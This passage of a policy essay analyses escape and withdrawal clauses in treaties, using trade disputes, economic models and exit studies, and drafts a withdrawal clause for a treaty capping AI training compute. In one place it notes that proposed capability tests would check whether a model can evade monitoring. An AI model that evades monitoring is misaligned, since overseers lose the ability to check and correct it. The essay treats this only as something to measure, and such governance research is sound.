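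| US leaves the ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | The same | US | Six months, with reasons | Nobody | None | A lawful exit and a new treaty, then a later arms build-up |
| US leaves the INF Treaty, 2019 | The same | US | Six months, with reasons | Nobody | None | Both sides suspended the treaty at once |
| Five states leave the Mine Ban Convention, 2025–26 | Any reason, but no war when notice ends | Each state on its reasons | Six months, with a full explanation | The other parties, informally | Other laws of war | All five left on schedule |
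| Ukraine suspends the same convention, 2025 | The convention has no suspension clause | Ukraine claimed the right | Notice a day late, without reasons | The other parties | The whole convention, in their view | The parties rejected the suspension, but mine use apparently continued |

Every government in the table gave reasons, though France gave Djibouti its reasons late, Russia only hinted at its own, and Ukraine left them out of its notice to the UN. Giving reasons was much easier than finding anyone who could test them while the answer still mattered. The Argentine and steel rulings came years after the measures, and nobody has ruled on North Korea's reasons. Only the parties to the mine ban treaty answered quickly, in Ukraine's case.

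Notice periods helped when governments used them for diplomacy. American negotiators kept North Korea in the NPT during its three-month notice period in 1993, and Bush and Putin signed a new arms treaty before the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. In 2003 the Security Council waited until the last day of North Korea's notice period to meet. The notice period for the INF Treaty made little difference in 2019 because the United States and Russia had already suspended the treaty.

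Review changed the official findings more than it changed what states did. The United States kept its import duties and labelling rules, and France still withheld its file. Argentina is the main exception, because the arbitrators in its cases could order it to pay compensation. This suggests asking what a state loses by invoking an exception or withdrawing, as well as who judges its reasons.

### Why an escape should have a price

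Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, built a model to explain why governments let each other break trade rules and why they attach a penalty to doing so. The model covers temporary departures from the rules. Two countries trade one good. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its own firm, but the weight it gives to those profits changes unpredictably as the firm gains or loses political influence. Each government knows how much pressure it is under today, but not how much the other is under or how much it will face itself next year.

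Without an escape clause, the two governments are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They both do better over time if they keep tariffs low, but each gains in any single period by raising its own. The usual solution is that each government threatens to end cooperation for good after one violation. This works until one government comes under so much pressure that it cheats anyway, and then both lose the whole agreement.

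An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs for one period and then return to the agreement if it visibly accepts a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner call the largest penalty a government will accept K. At K, the government is indifferent between accepting the penalty to stay in the agreement and cheating, which ends the agreement forever. If both the penalty and the gain from breaking the rules are above K, the government cheats and the agreement collapses. Otherwise, it follows the rules when the gain is smaller than the penalty and uses the clause when the gain is larger.

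A government will pay without being forced to, because continued cooperation is worth more to it than the payment. The institution only has to tell the other members that the government has paid. The payment also partly replaces a tribunal's judgment, because outsiders can't measure how badly a government needs to escape but can see whether it is willing to pay. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger 2004) likewise assumes that governments have private knowledge of the pressures on them. A clause can therefore leave the decision to the state, provided that using the clause costs the state something.

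Rosendorff and Milner's evidence comes mainly from the GATT. Article XIX lets a member restrict imports that are seriously injuring one of its industries. Before the WTO, a member that did so had to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation. Members used Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which target goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices and involve neither compensation nor retaliation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. The founders of the WTO tried to shift governments back towards Article XIX by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of a restriction.

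The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what governments must give in return for using a clause, since Article XIX also required the strictest proof of injury. The security exception fits the theory less well. It formally requires nothing in return, so the theory implies that governments should have used it constantly, yet they used it far less than antidumping duties. One reason is probably an informal deterrent, the fear of imitation that American officials voiced over dairy imports in 1951.

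### A worked example

Suppose a state's gain from escaping is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, only the state knows the number, and its partner loses 40 whenever the state escapes. If escaping carries no penalty, the state always escapes. It gains 50 on average and its partner loses 40, so the average joint gain is 10. The 40% of escapes that are worth less than 40 to the state do more harm than good.

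If the state must pay its partner 40 each time it escapes, it escapes only when its gain is above 40. This happens 60% of the time, and the gain then averages 70. The payment doesn't change the two states' combined total, so only the partner's loss of 40 is subtracted, and the average joint gain is 0.6 × (70 − 40) = 18. No other payment gives a higher average, because a lower one would allow some escapes that reduce the combined total and a higher one would block some that increase it.

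The joint result depends on whether the partner receives the payment. If the state loses 40 through delay, legal fees or ill will and its partner receives nothing, the average joint result is 0.6 × (70 − 40 − 40) = −6, which is worse than either free escape or no escape.

| Price | How often the state escapes | Joint result: partner loses 40 and receives the price | Joint result: partner loses 40 and the price is wasted | Joint result: partner loses 100 and receives the price |
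|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | −50 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 0 | −32 |
| 40 | 60% | 18 | −6 | −18 |
| 70 | 30% | 13.5 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| 100 | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Rosendorff and Milner's formal model, a state must give something up to escape, and its partner does not receive it. This requirement can still be worthwhile if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that escape is worth 10 to the state in nine years out of ten and 100 in the tenth, and that the partner loses 40 each time. If the state can escape freely, it does so every year, and the two states together lose an average of 21 a year. If it must give up 40 to escape, it does so only in the tenth year, and together they gain an average of 2 a year.

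The last column of the table, where the partner loses 100, is closer to a treaty on weapons. The state never gains more than 100 by escaping, so no escape leaves the two better off overall. At a price of 40 the state still escapes 60% of the time, and the two together lose 18 on average. The best price is therefore too high for the state ever to pay, which amounts to a ban. If the partner's loss is larger, the ban matters even more, and a state that overestimates its own gain may pay the price and leave anyway. Money can't make up for a lost city as it can for a lost shipment of steel, so a price the state can pay doesn't protect the partner from harm that great.

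### How treaties are written and left

Most withdrawal clauses require a state to wait before leaving, and few charge a fee. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70% of a sample of agreements had a withdrawal clause, while 19% had an escape clause, defined narrowly as one allowing temporary release. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had neither type of clause and no end date. The sample was drawn at random from UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of the same book. More than 80% of the economic agreements had a fixed end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

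In *Exit, No Exit*, a study of 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, Koremenos and Nau (2010) found that notice periods tend to be longer where each state is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports a related finding by Koremenos that waiting periods, the years that must pass before a party may leave at all, tend to be longer in treaties that governments use to restrict their own future choices. Some investment treaties continue to protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a state leaves. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, examine why states accept such different lengths of commitment.

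The NPT doesn't fit this pattern. The temptation to cheat is as strong in arms control as anywhere, but the treaty's notice period is shorter than those in most of the 86 agreements, according to Finke's comparison. Governments negotiating over their own survival were probably willing to let others withdraw at short notice so that they could do the same.

States rarely leave multilateral treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 32,021 ratifications and 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had any exits. The low rate is reassuring because most withdrawal clauses are easier to use than those in arms control treaties and require no reasons.

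The low numbers could mean that the clauses are well designed, or that most treaties require too little of their members for anyone to bother leaving. Some of the exits were administrative, as when a state replaced an old labour convention with a new one. But Helfer's count omits bilateral treaties, threats to leave, and notices that states revoked before they took effect, so it would miss exits like the American one from the ABM Treaty and threats like Iran's.

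### Does flexibility bring more members or deeper commitments?

A government should be more willing to join a treaty that it can leave, and the American Senate's attitude to the test ban in 1963 suggests that some are. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested a more specific version of this idea on 619 environmental agreements, mainly using signatures from 2004 to 2014. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them. States that cared only about their own freedom to leave should have preferred short notice periods, so they apparently also valued protection against another party's sudden exit.

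Peacock and colleagues also found that the more agreements a state had signed with a particular type of withdrawal clause, the more likely it was to sign another with the same type. They suggest that officials who advise on treaties prefer familiar wording, partly because it confirms their earlier advice. This may help explain why negotiators have kept reusing the supreme-interests formula of 1963. But the study covers a field in which one state's exit seldom puts another in immediate danger, so the finding on notice may not apply to weapons treaties.

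There is less evidence that flexibility produces deeper commitments. Rosendorff and Milner argue, as does Helfer, that governments promise more when they know they can get out, and trade scholars have long doubted that many countries would have signed the GATT without its escape clauses. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the treaty the same governments would have written without a way out.

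### What leaving costs in practice

Even a lawful exit carries an informal penalty, which Schmidt (2023) tried to measure in *Damaged Relations*. The study covers 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while the others stayed. It compares how often the treaty's members and non-members ratified other agreements with that state before and after it left. Members ratified 7.9% fewer such agreements in the seven years after the exit.

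Non-members did not react the same way, although they also knew about the exit. This counts against the common idea that leaving a treaty damages a state's reputation with everyone. Leaving seems to damage particular relationships, and the damage was greater when the exit attracted more attention. After exits from security and economic treaties, the damage also spread to agreements on other subjects.

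A loss of 7.9% might make a government hesitate to leave over a minor grievance, but it would hardly stop one that believed its survival was at stake, or one as committed to missile defence as the Bush administration was in 2001. The loss is also wasted in the sense used in the worked example, because the other members lose those agreements too and receive nothing for the harm the exit did them.

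### Where a price stops working

Raising the penalty for escape doesn't always help. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, if the penalty is above K, the first severe shock destroys the agreement. Helfer adds that governments may refuse to join on such terms, or may join and then break the rules. States have also left organizations whose founding treaties did not provide for withdrawal. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They returned within a few years, and the organizations treated the departures as temporary absences.

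Secret breach is more dangerous than open defiance because the other parties can respond to an exit they know about. Suppose that a state loses 40 by using a lawful escape and 100 if it is caught cheating, and that the chance of being caught is one in four. Its expected loss from cheating is then 25, so it will cheat. To make lawful escape the better choice, the parties would have to reduce the loss from it to below 25, raise the penalty for cheating above 160, or raise the chance of detection above 40%. The loss a treaty can impose on lawful escape without encouraging cheating therefore depends on how well its parties can detect violations.

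Court review can also lead a state to withdraw from a treaty. In October 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from a friendship treaty with Iran and from a protocol on disputes over diplomatic relations. Pending ICJ cases prompted both decisions, according to *Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements* (2019). A government that expects to lose in court may see leaving as less harmful to its interests than staying.

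Rosendorff and Milner assume that the two countries are identical, but treaty partners differ greatly in their power to collect what they are owed. If the weaker partner in the worked example can extract only 10 of the 40, the stronger state escapes 90% of the time. The weaker partner then loses 27 on average, while full payment would have left it no worse off. Schmidt finds that strong states lose agreements after an exit just as weak ones do. But a small country can rarely retaliate against a market it depends on, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself.

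The United States has recently left agreements without claiming an emergency. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the Trump administration justified leaving the UN climate convention and other bodies by calling them "contrary to the interests of the United States". In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, Arias judges that a wave of further withdrawals is unlikely and that the Paris climate agreement will probably continue. If so, the United States will still benefit from other countries' emissions cuts, because they cannot exclude it.

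## How an AI treaty's escape clause could be limited

Arms control treaties mostly limit withdrawal by making a state wait before it leaves, which has sometimes given diplomats time to act. The wait would achieve much less under a treaty that caps the training of AI models, because a state that keeps its chips can train a powerful model in about a month.

### Why notice alone fails

Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI computing power, is rated at 990 trillion operations a second. Chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is fair to assume they average 40% of that speed, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations.

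Most of the Claude models that Anthropic, an American company, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published that December by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for any agreement that relies on checking computing power, since the figure also covers the later stages of training. One reply points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models may have used more.

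The 29 days cover only the final training run. A state would also need data, skilled staff and many smaller experiments. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a state might need more operations. But even with three times as many, it would finish that run in 87 days, just within the NPT's three-month notice period.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Could other states find the site? |
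|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |

The treaty's limits still bind a state during its notice period, so it may not lawfully start the training run. It may still plan the run, collect the data and test the code on a small scale, then begin the run on the day it leaves. The other parties would then have about a month to react, regardless of the length of the notice period.

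### Separating the facts from the need

A supreme-interests clause lets the departing state decide both whether something has happened and whether it is grave enough to justify leaving. An AI treaty could separate these decisions, much as the WTO panel did in 2019 when it reviewed whether there was an emergency and left Russia to judge whether its measures were necessary. The treaty would list a few events that outsiders can check. A technical body would have several days to determine whether one of them had happened, and the state alone would decide whether its security required it to act.

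Large data centres make the most practical trigger. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Large sites are easier to detect partly because they use so much electricity. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk on an earlier version of the MIRI draft, Scher compares the power use of one H100 to that of an average home, so 10,000 of them use as much as a town.

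A finding within days is realistic for sites of that size. The MIRI draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Once the council approves an inspection, the party has 24 hours to open the site.

Chip counts become a less reliable measure of danger every year. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, used 90–99% of the computing when the European Union drafted its AI law. Developers now gain a lot from later stages and from distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a trigger of 10,000 chips would have to drop to about 1,100 within two years to correspond to the same level of ability, and it is doubtful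 that so few chips could be detected.

Regulators already have this problem when they set compute thresholds. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, because a threshold of 10^26 misses some capable models.

A trigger could instead be based on measurements of the model. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed that companies set shared limits using pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that loss doesn't reflect the later training. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. Anthropic would combine tests of what a finished model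 can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next one. Such tests measure the danger more directly, but a hostile outsider won't hand over its model for testing. They suit triggers that concern treaty members, while chip counts are probably the best measure available for everyone else.

### Naming the events in advance

Negotiators should agree on the list of events that justify withdrawal before any party wants to leave. A government could also add its own events when it joins, as Russia did in its START II ratification law, though the other parties would have to consent. They could then object to a vague item like "any other extraordinary situation" while nobody was trying to leave.

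A party looking for a way out could also use a published list to see which events it needs to bring about. Finke worries that someone might deliberately cause AI incidents to keep an AI agreement's limits in force. A party that wanted to leave might similarly let chips reach an outsider through a middleman and then cite the outsider's data centre as its reason for leaving. The treaty should therefore bar a party from relying on an event it helped to cause. The WTO panel left open whether a party may do so.

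No list of grounds for exit will cover every emergency. Negotiators in 2020, for example, would be unlikely to have anticipated models that improve by reasoning for longer, which became important in 2024. If a treaty allowed exit only on listed grounds, a government facing an unlisted emergency would probably break it.

### Suspension that runs out

A party with a real emergency often needs only temporary relief from one limit. The treaty could require it to suspend that limit, under inspection, before it could withdraw. The suspension would end after a fixed time unless most of the other parties voted to renew it, so a deadlock among them would end it. By contrast, Argentina could keep extending its own emergency law, and the American steel duties had no end date. The MIRI draft applies the same rule on a small scale to its 30-day emergency changes.

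Suspending treaty obligations works better for trade than for AI. A government can lower a tariff again, but a model trained during a two-month suspension still exists afterwards, and its owner can copy it in hours. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors demand a copy of any model from a monitored run, which helps them assess it but leaves the original with its owner. A suspension should therefore raise the limit only as far as the emergency requires.

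Rivals may vote against renewing a suspension because they want it to end, even if the danger continues. The state that needs the suspension may then conclude that it has to leave the treaty.

### Inspectors and chips during the notice period

To keep the notice period from being meaningless, as the INF Treaty's was, an AI treaty would have to require that limits and inspections continue until its last day. It would also have to remove the departing state's vote on how inspectors carry out the inspections.

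Auditing alone is too weak to constrain a large power that has announced it is leaving a treaty, because audits have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job their chips run, so that auditors can verify a slowdown. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A country with a million H100s could still hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 48 days.

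The stronger measure, which the MIRI draft requires, is to remove or disable the chips before a state leaves. States have accepted comparable losses as members of a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap, and governments have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention and verifiably destroyed most of them. But those states gave up weapons in return for others doing the same, and a state that is leaving gets no such concession.

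Locks built into the chips would be less drastic than destroying them, but Scher explains that the locks would have to resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take two to five years to develop, though they think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

Inspectors could also cut the fast connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires the groups to exchange results constantly, but running an existing model requires very little traffic between them, so a country could keep its AI services while losing its ability to train big models. The country could reconnect the cables, so this works only with seals and inspectors on site. It will also work less well if developers learn to train over slow connections.

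### Duties that survive exit

Several proposals for the NPT would keep inspectors in place after a state leaves. An AI treaty could similarly require a former member to give inspectors access to its large data centres for five years, by which time most of the chips it left with would be out of date. The treaty could also require the state to keep secret what it had learned from inspecting others, and to promise not to pass chips to states that refuse inspection.

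A state that has left a treaty has little reason to keep admitting inspectors unless the remaining members can withhold something it wants. With an AI treaty, they may be able to withhold chips. Scher cautiously estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips. Governments that control the supply could stop selling to a former member that shut out inspectors. This threat would work well against most countries but poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would become less effective against China as China builds its own supply chain.

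### A model clause

The clause below illustrates how these devices could fit together. It assumes a treaty that caps training runs at 10^25 operations and requires inspection of large data centres. A "large site" means one with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, enough to reach the cap in 29 days.

1. **Events.** A party may invoke this article if a state outside the treaty is building or running a large site closed to inspectors; if another party has exceeded the cap, hidden a large site or refused an inspection; or if another event has occurred that all parties have added to this list. A party may not rely on an event it helped to cause.
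2. **Finding.** Nine inspectors, none from the states concerned, decide by majority within ten days whether the event has happened. They may examine secret evidence but must say how far they relied on it. Their finding stands unless all parties reject it.
3. **Need.** Each party decides for itself whether the event requires it to act, and publishes its reasons.
4. **Suspension.** After a finding, any party may exceed the cap under inspection for 60 days. It may train only up to the level that the inspectors think the state responsible could reach within six months. The suspension ends when the event does, or after 60 days unless most of the other parties renew it.
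5. **Exit after a finding.** If the event continues once the suspension has ended, a party may leave on 90 days' notice and keep its chips.
6. **Exit without a finding.** A party may leave for any stated reason on 12 months' notice. Within 120 days it must move the chips in its large sites abroad, or disconnect them under seal. It remains bound until inspectors certify that it has done so.
7. **During notice.** The cap and inspections continue, and the departing party has no vote. If it shuts out inspectors, the others may suspend the cap at once. It may cancel its notice but may not revive it later.
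8. **After exit.** For five years the former party admits inspectors to its large sites, protects the other parties' secrets and sends no chips to states that refuse inspection.
9. **Other grounds.** The parties use this article in place of the general law's grounds for suspending or leaving a treaty.

The 120 days in paragraph 6 match the time the MIRI draft allows for gathering chips into monitored sites. Paragraph 7 prevents a party from pausing a withdrawal notice and reviving it years later, as North Korea did. Without paragraph 9, a party could avoid the whole procedure by claiming a material breach or changed circumstances.

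| Day | If the inspectors find the event | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A party names the event and submits its evidence | The same |
| 2 | The accused state has acknowledged the claim | The same |
| 5 | The accused state has answered it | The same |
| 6–9 | Inspectors visit, or study the site from outside | The same |
| 10 | They publish the finding | The same |
| 11 | The suspension may begin | The party may give 12 months' notice |
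| 70 | The suspension ends unless the others renew it | Chip removal continues |
| 71 | The party may give 90 days' notice | Chip removal continues |
| 131 | The notice period continues | The chips must be abroad or under seal |
| 161 | The party leaves with its chips | The notice period continues |
| 376 | Inspections continue | The party leaves, if inspectors have certified the removal |

### Four situations

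#### An outsider builds a large data centre

If a state outside the treaty starts to build a site for 100,000 chips and refuses inspection, the inspectors should easily be able to make a finding within ten days. The construction will be visible in satellite images, and the site will need as much electricity as 100,000 homes. The suspension also gives the state a reason to let inspectors in, because the suspension ends if it does.

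The clause works less well after that. If the outsider builds as fast as the quickest developers have, it finishes around day 120 and could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations by the end of the six months. Paragraph 4 would let every party train up to that level, 24 times the cap, before the outsider had switched on any chips. The treaty's members could then create the models they joined to prevent. They would do better to cut off the outsider's chip supply first and treat suspension as a last resort.

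If the other parties refuse to renew the suspension, a worried member must observe the old cap from day 71 to day 160, even though the outsider's site opens in the middle of that period. Starting the notice on day 11 would shorten it from 90 days to 30, but every suspension would then also serve as a waiting period for withdrawal.

The outsider might spread its chips over many small sites or rent chips instead, and the clause would miss such a project. Epoch AI thinks the best-funded AI developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so there is a lot of it elsewhere.

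#### A party is caught cheating

A member that hides 20,000 chips can reach the cap in about two weeks. If another party complains, that member can either admit inspectors, who will find the chips, or refuse, which is itself a listed event. The INF dispute lasted years, partly because nobody could establish a missile's range. Under the AI treaty, the complaining party gets a finding on day 10 even if the accused state doesn't respond.

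But the finding comes too late to prevent the training, since the violator has probably been at work for months. The other parties may use the suspension to catch up, or they may leave the treaty. Neither removes the illegal model, and nobody can force a great power to surrender it. The clause protects honest parties from being left behind, but it depends on intelligence services and whistleblowers to discover the site.

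#### A party invents a threat

If a government that wants to escape the cap claims that a neighbour has a secret AI programme, and inspectors find no site, the claim allows neither a suspension nor a quick exit. The government may still leave, but it must wait a year and give up the chips in its large sites. The clause works best in this case, and it is a big improvement on the ABM Treaty, under which the United States never had to identify a particular event.

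A claim that is partly true is harder to stop. A neighbour may run a large site for ordinary customers but keep inspectors out to protect military data. The site meets the condition in paragraph 1 whatever its purpose, so a party that had wanted to exceed the cap for years could use it as an excuse. Russia won at the WTO in a similar way, because its emergency was real even if its motives were mixed. The ceiling in paragraph 4 limits what the party gains but does not eliminate it.

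#### A leading power wants to race

A country with a million H100s might decide that it can build a decisive lead. With no listed event to cite, it would be obliged to give 12 months' notice and let inspectors seal its chips, but it would be much more likely to expel the inspectors. It would then need three days to perform 10^26 operations, and perhaps a month to train a model that takes ten times as many.

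The clause would not stop a leading power that decided to race. It makes the breach obvious, since a country that expels inspectors can't pretend to be withdrawing lawfully, and it immediately releases the other parties from the treaty, but that mainly lets them join the race. Only physical controls would hold a leading power to the treaty, either chips already stored in other countries or locks it could not open alone. A government planning to race would never agree to those controls, but one that feared its rivals more than it trusted its own chances might.

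### Objections to outside review

Great powers may refuse outside review, as the United States has done at the WTO. But Washington and Moscow accepted hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. A finding about chips is closer to those inspections than to a ruling on what a country's security requires, and under the model clause it never bars a state from leaving. The powers would find the duty to give up chips hardest to accept. If they rejected it, inspectors could still publish nonbinding findings, roughly as the mine ban parties did with Ukraine.

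When a council needs consensus, as in the MIRI draft, a single member can block a true finding. The remedy is to reverse the default, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against them. Yet no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, and voting rules can't make a government willing to accuse a powerful neighbour.

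Some evidence will be secret, especially if it comes from spies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a partial answer. METR, an outside research group, examined confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove anything not public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Paragraph 2 of the model clause copies this arrangement. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had also agreed to the review, while a government accused by its rival's spies will say they fabricated the evidence. North Korea dismissed the IAEA's case in 1993 partly because it drew on American intelligence. Triggers that inspectors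 can prove without secrets, such as a site's size or a locked gate, are much safer.

Locks on chips would give rivals leverage over a country's economy, which is a good reason to avoid remote switches, at least until engineers can make them secure. Disconnecting chips under seal is slower and easier to reverse, but it happens only after notice and leaves hospitals and businesses with working AI. Storing chips abroad would similarly make their owner dependent on the host country, so the owner might spread them among several countries.

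Finally, a state that finds it too hard to leave may cheat instead. Cheating is much more likely to be caught at a site with 100,000 chips than at one with 500, so the duty in paragraph 6 to give up chips applies only to large sites. Making it easy to leave does not prevent cheating either. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a party leave on three months' notice, and according to Finke none ever has, yet President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. A state that expects to escape detection would rather stay in the treaty, because it can keep the weapon while the other parties restrain themselves.

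### The case for an easy exit

A serious argument for leaving the exit open, despite the risk, is that some governments would never sign a treaty without one. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. A treaty that the United States and China can leave in four months would slow AI development more than one they refuse to join.

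The limits could also be wrong. Nobody knows how many operations make a model dangerous, and a cap that turned out to be far too low would deprive people of new medicines and higher incomes for no gain in safety. If one government could veto any change to the cap, the others' best means of getting it corrected would be the possibility that they might leave. A state that leaves lawfully also does so openly, which warns everyone, and it can come back, as the United States did after its first withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement.

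These are good reasons to let a government decide for itself whether to leave, but weaker reasons to let it take a million working chips with it the same day. A country that changes its mind about AI can usually wait some months before acting. The other parties need that time much more than they would after an exit from a climate treaty, because rejoining the AI treaty would not undo a model trained in the meantime.

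How strict the exit terms should be depends on the purpose of the cap. If the parties mainly want to slow down and learn, a short agreement with an easy exit loses little when someone leaves. If they believe that one model above the cap could kill everyone, a single exit could defeat the agreement's purpose, and they should insist on removing the chips even if fewer states join. Negotiators could also tighten the terms over time. A first agreement might require only notice, inspection and a finding of fact, and set a date to reconsider chip locks after the two to five years that Scher and colleagues expect the locks to need.
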